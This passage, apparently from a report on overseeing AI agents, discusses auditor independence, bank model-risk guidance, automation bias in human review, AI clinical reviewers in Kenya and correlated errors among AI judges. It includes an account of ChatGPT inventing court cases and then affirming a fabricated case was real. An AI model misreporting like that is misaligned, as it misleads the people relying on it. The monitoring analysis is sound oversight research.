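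Reputation gives a large audit firm some reason to be honest even when the client pays, as defenders of client payment argue, because the firm has more to lose from a scandal than one client is worth. Andersen had far more reputation to protect than a small pollution auditor in Gujarat, but it still approved Enron's accounts, and the scandal destroyed the firm. Reputation also works slowly, because clients and investors first have to find out that the auditor was wrong.

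Accountants are now offering to review AI systems too. *A new frontier*, in the Journal of Accountancy, presents their professional standards on objectivity and independence as an advantage in this work. The rule on other services is easy to apply to AI reviews: a firm that helped to build or tune an agent should not review it.

A reviewer's independence from the client is less useful if the client decides what the reviewer examines. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the accounting software company Caseware told the magazine about "scope negotiation", a stage before the examination when the vendor considers which risks from its AI it wants to guard against. Those choices later help determine the criteria. An honest accountant could then confirm that a lending agent has good security and clear lines of responsibility without testing whether it refuses loans to the wrong people. The buyer or regulator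 should therefore set the questions before anyone hires the reviewer.

### Effective challenge in American banks

Banks have long used statistical models to make loans and measure risk, and their own staff usually check the models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on these checks, known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed.

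Reviewers need the right incentives, competence and influence to challenge a model effectively. Their incentives are better when they are separate from the people who built the model and their pay does not depend on its launch. They need enough competence to understand the model and question its assumptions. Their influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. Bass at Andersen was competent and willing to object, but he had too little influence to stop the firm from removing him.

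Regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, keeps effective challenge in a similar form. Reviewers should have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. Banks should also watch for conflicts of interest between the teams that develop models and those that validate them (check that they work as intended).

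The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model management. The guidance states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the work, not the validators' place in the organisation. Rigour is what matters, but the Gujarat auditors were much more rigorous when their clients no longer chose and paid them.

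The revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The Federal Reserve explains that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to decide what controls they need. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. If a bank uses a machine-learning model to predict whether applicants will repay, and an AI agent to read each application, run the model and send out the offer, the guidance covers the model but not the agent.

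The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin announced a plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* observed that, in the meantime, bankers had to sort out many of the concerns about agents on their own. In September, Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

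The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its bank examiners, announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the name the agency adopted for AI after an executive order. In the framework, the OCC (2026) advises examiners that uses with more serious consequences may warrant "more independent validation". It rates risk by what could go wrong and how much the system can do without people, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need more checking than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

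The OCC's framework creates no new duties for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The firm adds that how independent the review is may depend on the possible consequences, how quickly the system changes and how much the bank relies on outside suppliers. Frequent changes are a reason to check an agent more often, but they don't seem to justify a less independent reviewer. Neither the April guidance nor the November framework requires a bank to have an independent reviewer challenge its AI agents.

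### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, an American company, uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans for partner banks. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart would charge a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, nearly $3,500 more over a five-year loan than an otherwise similar graduate of New York University. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, though no court or regulator had ordered them to. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

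The monitor tested whether Upstart's model produced worse results for groups that American law protects from discrimination, such as Black applicants and women. It also examined whether the information the model used could stand in for race or another protected characteristic, and it looked for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that would serve the lender about as well with smaller gaps between groups. The monitor found that the existing model approved Black applicants less often than white applicants and identified alternatives that might narrow the gap.

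Upstart and the monitor never agreed on whether the company should adopt such an alternative, because they disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should have to give up for a fairer model. Roughly speaking, the monitor was willing to accept a loss within the statistical uncertainty of the measurement. Upstart objected that even a small loss could matter to its business. The final report, in March 2024, left the disagreement unresolved.

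This was a question of values as well as statistics, so more testing could not have settled it. The agreement could have settled it by stating in advance how much accuracy the lender would give up for a given reduction in the gap, or by naming someone to decide. By the standard of effective challenge, the monitor had the competence and far better incentives than Upstart's own staff, but it could only recommend changes. Publication gave it some influence, because regulators and other lenders could read about the unresolved disagreement, whereas an internal reviewer's objections might never have become public.

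### Four grades of control over the auditor

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) instead propose four grades of independence, based on who controls the auditor. The table applies these grades to the cases in this section and to the Utah pilot, where the company's own doctors review its agent's prescriptions.

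| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | An agent that writes a monthly report on its own errors |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Doctronic's doctors in Utah; a bank's model validators, if they report to the same managers as the developers |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | Gujarat's usual auditors; Arthur Andersen at Enron; company auditors today |
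| 3 | Another party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access | Gujarat's auditors under the new system |

The Upstart monitor falls between grades 2 and 3. Upstart's critics helped choose it, which most clients do not allow, but Upstart also had a say and had entered the arrangement voluntarily.

The grades are useful but coarse. Andersen in 2000 and a company auditor today both get a 2, although Sarbanes-Oxley has since taken away much of management's power over the auditor. A bank validation team with its own reporting line to the board doesn't fit neatly into grade 1 or grade 2.

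The top grade, 3, can also be too generous. Ghanem and Al-Bander give it to assessment by a "notified body", an organisation that European governments authorise to check products, including some high-risk AI systems. A 2 seems more accurate, because the EU's AI Act generally lets the provider of such a system choose its notified body, much as a plant in Gujarat could choose among certified auditors.

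A 3 also does not guarantee that the auditor is neutral, because the grades measure only independence from the audited party, and whoever appoints the auditor may have an interest of their own. An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a good reason to want them found, while one that pays for the treatment an agent approves may prefer a reviewer who concludes that the agent approves too much. A designer therefore also needs to ask what the appointing party would gain from each result.

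To estimate how much control matters, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an auditor who has caught a fault reports it with a probability of 0 at grade 0, 0.6 at grade 1, 0.9 at grade 2 and 1 at grade 3. They chose these values rather than measuring them. In their model, switching from an external firm paid by the client to one appointed by a regulator raises the share of missed faults that the audit finds and reports from 77.3% to 85.9% in the worst case they consider. The gain is small because they assume that client-paid auditors report nine in ten of the faults they catch.

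Evidence from Gujarat suggests that this assumption can be far too optimistic. Auditors there reported about 35% of violations at grade 2 and 86% at grade 3. The comparison is imperfect because some auditors probably never took the measurements and so had nothing to conceal. The new system also added re-checks and bonuses, as well as changing who paid the auditors. An auditor of a large public company also has more to lose from a false report. But a client that pays for a review can discourage the reviewer from looking for problems as well as from reporting them, and the model's reporting probability covers only the reporting.

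Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade how far the auditor shares AI components with the agent and how easily someone could have altered the evidence. They use the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade, so a high grade for control cannot make up for a low one elsewhere. For example, an auditor appointed by a regulator would get a 0 overall if it ran the agent's own AI model on reports the agent had written about itself.

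The suggested provisional minimums for control are grade 1 for low-risk systems, grade 2 for high-risk systems and grade 3 where safety is critical. For an agent that prescribes drugs or refuses loans, grade 2 seems too low unless someone the operator does not pay also re-checks a random sample of the reviewer's work. Where no regulator will appoint a reviewer, the hospitals or banks that buy an agent could pool their money to hire one. These buyers would also have reasons to want a favourable report, because they had already bought the product, but the developer could no longer replace a reviewer who found too many problems.

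## Setting up human review so that it catches errors

Even a reviewer with no reason to protect the decision-maker can miss a mistake if she sees the first decision before making her own. In most human review of AI agents, a person sees the agent's proposed prescription or draft ruling and then approves or changes it. In blind review, the reviewer decides without seeing the first decision, and somebody compares the two afterwards.

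### Why reviewers repeat the first answer

Seeing a proposed answer first changes what a reviewer looks for. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" on a referral searches the X-ray for signs of pneumonia, and may treat a faint shadow she would otherwise have ignored as confirmation. Psychologists call this effect of early information on later judgements anchoring. The doctor may believe she has checked the diagnosis when she has mostly looked for evidence in its favour.

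If an agent is right in 99% of cases, a reviewer who approves everything is also right in 99% of cases, with almost no work. After a few hundred correct decisions, careful reading starts to feel pointless.

A reviewer can often approve an AI system's decision with one click, but disagreeing takes more effort. She usually has to explain herself, delay the case and perhaps argue with a senior colleague, and she may turn out to be wrong.

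All of this applies to human colleagues as well as machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a first answer from software without enough checking.

### The Brandon Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a plastic bag of detonators in a van near one of the stations and sent images of the prints to the FBI. The fullest account of what followed is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Office of the Inspector General, the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog.

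Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, searched for one of the prints in databases covering more than 47 million people. The software listed the 20 closest candidates from its criminal file, and Green decided that the print belonged to the fourth, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield.

FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. Michael Wieners, the unit chief, chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience. Like all FBI verifiers, Massey knew that a colleague had already declared a match. He confirmed it on 19 March, and Wieners agreed too. Part of the print had given Wieners "heartburn from the get-go" because it did not look like Mayfield's finger, but he accepted Green's explanation for the difference.

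According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, at least two more examiners looked at the prints informally. Both saw differences as well as similarities, but neither had enough time to finish the comparison. One of them may have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. Another unit chief then did what the FBI called a peer review of the report, which checked its format but not the comparison. By 20 March at least six people had seen the prints or the report, but only Green and Massey had formally compared the prints.

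Spanish police told the FBI on 13 April that the print was not Mayfield's. The FBI stood by its identification, sent Wieners to Madrid to defend it, and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. A court appointed its own fingerprint expert, Kenneth Moses, who agreed with the FBI. On 19 May the Spanish police reported that they had matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield went free the next day, after two weeks in custody, and the FBI later apologised.

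The two men's prints were unusually similar, and ten of the details that Green used to identify Mayfield also fitted Daoud. But the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that Green's reasoning then became circular. After finding those ten similarities, he began to read further details from Mayfield's clear prints into the blurred print from Madrid. The examiners also explained away many differences one by one. Each explanation may have been plausible alone, but together they required too many coincidences.

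The watchdog did not find enough evidence to blame the verification procedure. Massey declined an interview and had left no notes of his reasoning, and Moses made the same mistake although he had no FBI colleagues to please. But the watchdog did find signs that the procedure was weak. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his own review. Examiners said it was extremely unusual to refuse to verify an identification, and Wieners had not needed to settle any disputes since becoming chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

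Moses was independent by the usual standard, because the court had appointed him and the FBI had no control over him. But he knew that the FBI had already announced a match, so his mistake could have come from the similarity of the prints, from knowing the FBI's answer, or from both. Knowing the first answer does not guarantee agreement, since the Spanish examiners also knew it and rejected it.

### What fingerprint tests suggest about blind review

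An FBI committee set up after the error recommended testing how accurate examiners were. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. They chose difficult pairs, including near-matches found by searching a database of more than 58 million people.

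Examiners wrongly declared a match (a false positive) in six of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, or 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a true match (a false negative) in 7.5% of comparisons, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. An average of 23 people examined each pair, so the researchers could check whether other examiners made the same mistake. No two examiners made the same false positive. For example, of the 30 examiners who saw one of the misleading pairs, one declared a match and 24 correctly ruled it out.

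Examiners were more likely to share false negatives, in which they wrongly ruled out a match. These errors made up 5.3% of decisions on matching pairs, including pairs where the examiner judged the print unusable. If examiners' mistakes were unrelated, two examiners would both make this error on about 0.3% of matching pairs (5.3% × 5.3%). Ulery and colleagues estimated a higher rate, 0.85%, because some distorted prints misled many examiners. A second examiner would therefore repeat about 16% of these errors (0.85 ÷ 5.3), or one in six, and catch the rest.

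*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports similar results from a later test using the FBI's newer and larger database.

| | 2011 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 169 | 156 |
| False positives | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| False negatives, as a share of all matching pairs | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| False positives that another examiner repeated | None | None |
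| False negatives that another examiner repeated | About 16% (calculated) | 15% |

*Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, a Miami-Dade police study of 109 examiners, found that adding a second examiner lowered the false positive rate from 3.0% to zero and the false negative rate from 7.5% to 2.9%.

These results suggest that blind review would catch most fingerprint errors, but they do not show how much worse informed review is, because no examiner in the 2011 and 2025 tests saw another examiner's answer. A blind examiner might also have wrongly matched the print to Mayfield, because his print was so similar to Daoud's.

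The 2011 test casts doubt on the FBI's record of undisputed identifications. In 4.8% of decisions on matching pairs, the examiner did not make an identification even though most others did. The test prints were harder than everyday ones, but thousands of cases should still have produced some disputes. Those disputes may have gone unrecorded. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) says that if one verifier declined to confirm a match, a supervisor could choose another without recording it.

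The FBI now requires examiners to record what they see in the crime-scene print before they look at any suspect's prints, and to note later additions on a separate photograph. When a case depends on a single print, a second examiner from another team reviews it blind, using an unmarked photograph. The FBI sends these examiners exclusions and inconclusive results as well as matches, since anyone who received only matches would know the first answer. It tried adding decoy prints but found that preparing them took too long. Examiners told the watchdog that they could not guess the first conclusion from the material they received.

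### Doctors who saw wrong AI advice

In a 2023 study of automation bias, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the supposed AI was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

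More recent trials have used language models, which give reasons along with their answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the original recommendations, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

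Doctors given the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8 to 20). The difference was 18 points for choosing the right leading diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

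The average understates the harm from flawed advice, because only three of the six cases included it. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether these doctors would have done better on their own.

Training evidently did not remove the problem, though it may have reduced it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias. A warning in the training manual might meet that requirement, but it probably would not prevent the bias, since these doctors had far more training than that and still showed it.

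Warnings about particular cases may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and each recommendation came with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial does not show whether the benefit came from the test result, the ratings of each recommendation, or both. Three other language models produced the ratings, so the benefit may depend on their detecting ChatGPT's errors.

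Average accuracy can hide how well people catch a machine's errors. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested doctors and medical students on 21 images of eardrums. With advice from a pretend AI that was wrong on three images, their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but the gap between their accuracy on images the AI got right and on those it got wrong also widened. The advice helped overall because most of it was correct. Reviewers are there to catch the errors, though, so anyone evaluating a review should report accuracy on those cases separately.

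### Judging before or after seeing the AI

An obvious remedy is to make the reviewer commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 American doctors, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 first gave their own answers using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI, a customised version of GPT-4, also compared the doctor's answers with its own and commented on the differences.

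| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors using conventional resources only | 75% |
| Doctors who judged first, then saw the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for treatment, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

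The trial shows which order produces better diagnoses with a good AI, but it leaves open whether judging first catches more of the AI's errors. The AI alone outscored the unaided doctors, and the researchers did not plant any mistakes in its advice, so a doctor who simply copied it would have done well.

When doctors judged cases first and then saw the AI's answer, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12. A reviewer who can revise her answer after seeing the AI's may abandon a correct answer.

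The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis. All three appeared in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it had already received the doctor's answers. If a designer wants two independent opinions, the software must not have access to the reviewer's answer either.

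### Reviewing an AI's patient interviews

Google has tested a system, g-AMIE, that interviews patients by text but may not give them individual medical advice. After the interview, it writes a medical note, proposes a diagnosis and treatment plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor reviews and edits these in an interface called the clinician cockpit and decides what to tell the patient. The doctor can do this at any convenient time because the patient is no longer waiting.

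*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) reports a randomised test of g-AMIE, a Google AI system that interviews patients but is not allowed to give them advice. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. The comparison groups, one of primary care doctors and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, worked under the same restriction, and a doctor reviewed all the work, including g-AMIE's. Evaluators rated g-AMIE's interviews, notes and proposed plans more highly than the clinicians', and its final plans were also better after the doctors' review. Doctors spent less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than they had spent on whole consultations in Google's earlier research, although that comparison is between separate studies.

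The comparison groups were not working as they normally would, since doctors rarely interview a patient without being allowed to advise her. The main measure was the quality of the plan the doctor finally approved. A good draft would score well even if the doctor approved it unread, so the result is a poor measure of how many of g-AMIE's errors the doctors caught. The reviewing doctors also saw the AI's proposed diagnosis while making their decision, which is the arrangement most likely to produce anchoring. The study is therefore better evidence that doctors can review at a convenient time than that their review is a reliable safeguard.

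### Fabricated citations in court

Some errors are so easy to check for that anchoring can hardly explain why people miss them. For example, language models sometimes cite nonexistent court decisions when drafting legal arguments. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case in about a minute, so checking a filing with 20 citations takes perhaps 20 minutes.

Lawyers often file AI-generated material without checking it for errors. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with AI-fabricated material. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025, when he was adding several a day, and it covers only filings in which somebody noticed the fabrication.

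In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a second lawyer could have prevented the error. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited, several of which ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers could not find the invented cases, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one was real, and it answered that it was. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

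A lawyer's duty to check filings predates AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims. LoDuca broke this rule by trusting a colleague he had known for years. The judge did not object to lawyers using AI for help, provided they made sure their filings were accurate.

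A law firm could make it harder to skip checking citations by requiring a copy of every cited decision, downloaded from a legal database, before anyone files a document. Software could download the copies cheaply. A person would still have to read the decisions, because a real case may not support the argument it is cited for.

### Choosing the conditions of review

Blind review costs more than informed review because the reviewer has to do the work again. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an agent errs in 1% of cases, an uncorrected error costs $20,000, and informed reviewers correct 60% of errors for $30 a case. If blind review raised that to 80%, it would prevent another $40 of losses per case. But it might double the reviewer's time, adding $30, and produce more disagreements. If an extra 5% of cases led to disputes that cost $100 each to settle, that would add $5 per case. Blind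 review would then come out ahead by $5 a case. If an uncorrected error cost only $5,000, blind review would lose $25 a case. The 20-point improvement is an assumption, and nobody has measured it well for AI agents, so a designer should try both methods before paying for blind review in every case.

The extra work also depends on the decision. A doctor can decide in a few minutes whether a prescription should continue, but an arbitrator who reviewed a construction award blind would have to write a second award. She could instead read the parties' submissions and note her view of the main issues before opening the draft. This kind of compromise can add little time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who judged first took an average of 57 seconds (about 9%) longer per case, or 92 seconds (about 15%) longer if the researchers left out those who had not followed the instructions.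 But the reviewer may change a correct answer once she sees the draft.

Reviewers should normally see the original evidence before the agent's summary. A doctor who reads only the summary cannot notice that the agent misread the label on a pill bottle or left out a side effect that the patient mentioned. Reading the originals takes longer and exposes more private information to more people.

Some information is better kept from reviewers. When the laboratory reconsidered the match to Mayfield, the examiners knew that he was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist. Wieners admitted that they might have been more sceptical if Mayfield had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising. Hiding such details means paying someone to prepare the files, and that person may remove something relevant.

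Another option is to show reviewers an answer but hide whether it came from a machine. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists reviewed readings of babies' brain scans by either an AI system or a junior radiologist. They identified the source correctly in 27% of cases, guessed wrongly in 25% and were unsure in the rest. Hiding the source might reduce automation bias, but reviewers can still anchor on the answer. This method also requires human decisions to mix with the agent's, which is expensive if the agent was meant to replace them.

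The time reviewers have for each case limits what they can notice. The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent more than ten minutes on each case, and the two FBI examiners who had doubts about Mayfield's print ran out of time. In the earlier example of an agent making 20,000 decisions a day, two-minute reviews needed 83 doctors. Ten-minute reviews would need about 417, or the same 83 doctors could review about 4,000 cases, a fifth of the total. Whether 83 doctors should spend two minutes on every case or ten minutes on a fifth of them depends on how many errors they miss when they hurry. A minimum time does not guarantee attention, since a bored reviewer can leave the file open while doing something else.

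A cap on daily caseload protects reviewers from pressure to speed up but creates queues. At ten minutes a case, a doctor can review 48 cases in an eight-hour day. If the number of cases due for review rose from 4,000 to 6,000 a day, the 83 doctors would fall behind by about 2,000 cases each day. The operator would need reserve reviewers, or patients would have to wait and some of them would run out of medicine. The rules should specify in advance what happens to the extra cases, because the easiest response is to let the agent's decisions through without review.

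Written reasons help investigators understand a failed review, as Massey's missing notes showed. They can also improve the review if the reviewer has to write down what she sees before she learns the agent's answer, as FBI examiners now do with the crime-scene print. If only overrides need an explanation, approving becomes the easier choice, so approvals should need one too. Writing a one-minute note on each of 4,000 cases a day would take about 67 hours, the work of more than eight doctors. Reviewers will be tempted to paste in the same sentence every time, but a specific question, such as which blood pressure reading justified the renewal, is harder to answer without opening the file.

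## Using an AI system as the reviewer

Careful human review of every decision is usually too expensive. In the earlier example, an agent's 20,000 daily decisions would take 417 doctors to review. An AI reviewer can read each case in seconds and finish before the decision takes effect. In a Kenyan trial of one such reviewer, the AI cost about $0.04 per patient. At that rate, reviewing 20,000 cases a day would cost about $800.

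At that price, the cost of reading hardly affects the result of the rule for deciding when review is worthwhile. That result depends mainly on how many of the agent's errors the AI reviewer catches and how many good decisions it wrongly flags, because a person usually has to deal with every flag.

### AI review in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where patients are seen by clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year under supervision. In early 2025 it gave half of these officers, chosen at random within each clinic, AI Consult, a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Whenever a clinician finished part of a patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, the software checked the notes so far and returned a colour. Green meant no concern. Clinicians could choose whether to open a yellow warning, but a red one appeared as a pop-up that they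 had to acknowledge before continuing. They still made the final decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table gives the results for the main study period, which began after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

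| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

The study did not show that patients in the AI group recovered better. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. The typical visit also took longer in the AI group, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

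*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports a later randomised trial of almost the same tool, which looked at outcomes more closely. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool.

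Some patients benefited. In a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She says she would normally have missed it.

### Getting people to act on the warnings

Penda also had to work out how and when to show the warnings. An earlier version of AI Consult required clinicians to click a button for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the checks automatic, but the timing was hard to get right. If a warning arrived as the patient left for the pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the treatment and found it awkward to change it. Red warnings also appeared too often at first, including for gaps in the patient's history that were normal at these clinics, so Penda made the threshold more lenient.

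At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with red warnings unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software recorded its warnings but did not display them. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians individually and recruited a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool. It also showed clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share then fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at 40%.

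In the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4%, which could have been chance, compared with 13% afterwards. An operator who buys an AI reviewer and simply switches it on may get a result closer to the 4%.

Too much pressure to accept the warnings would cause a different problem by adding to automation bias. In the later trial, which added no incentives to use the tool, experts examined 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% as safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 20% of them, partly followed 57% and ignored the rest. But about 4% of the warnings were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and clinicians judged on how many warnings they clear have a reason to follow those too.

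The tool also missed many errors. Korom and colleagues report that doctors found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the final treatment signal was green, compared with 68% where it was red. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, since two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed. A green signal can lower a case's priority for human review, but it is poor evidence that the case contains no mistake.

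At Penda, software was checking people. A language model and a clinical officer learn in very different ways, so they have a good chance of making mistakes on different patients. That advantage may disappear when one AI system reviews another. There is a hint of this in the study, where the measured reduction in treatment errors was 13% when doctors rated the visits and 22% when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians who worked with one language model may have written notes that scored well with another.

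### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Correlated errors are errors that two judges tend to make on the same cases. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss p × p. The correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how far the misses coincide, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they always fall on the same cases. Then:

share of errors that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

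The second term is the extra overlap, which is zero when the misses are unrelated. When ρ is 1, it raises the total to p, so the second reviewer catches no errors that the first missed. The table assumes that each reviewer misses 10% of errors and that an agent makes 200 errors a day (1% of 20,000 decisions).

| Correlation (ρ) | Errors that both miss | Errors that escape each day | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
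|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 11 | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 20 | 0% |

Human fingerprint examiners did fairly well by this measure. In the 2011 test, different examiners wrongly ruled out some of the same matches, and the amount of overlap implies a correlation of about 0.11 between their errors.

When the reviewers miss different shares, pA and pB, the formula becomes:

share of errors that both miss = pA × pB + ρ√(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

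This version shows that a less accurate second reviewer can be the better choice if its misses are less correlated with the first reviewer's. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10% of errors. Adding a second that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, leaves 5.5% of errors undetected. Adding one that misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.1, leaves only 3.2%. The same arithmetic applies to an agent and its reviewer if the agent's own mistake counts as the first miss.

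For a larger panel, a formula from survey sampling gives the effective number of reviewers. If n reviewers have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number of judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges soon helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand judges are equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

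### How often AI models make the same mistakes

The nine-judge example comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven families (groups of related models from one developer). The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 examples, and the most common label counted as correct.

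The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely ahead of the best single model at 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 examples, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

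Many of the examples were ambiguous, so some of these errors may only be disagreements with popular opinion. But Kohli found almost the same effective number of independent judges, 2.0, on a separate test with fixed correct answers. Panels of ten people did better, and were worth an estimated four to six independent judges on the sentence test and two similar ones. The models in the study are now a generation or more old.

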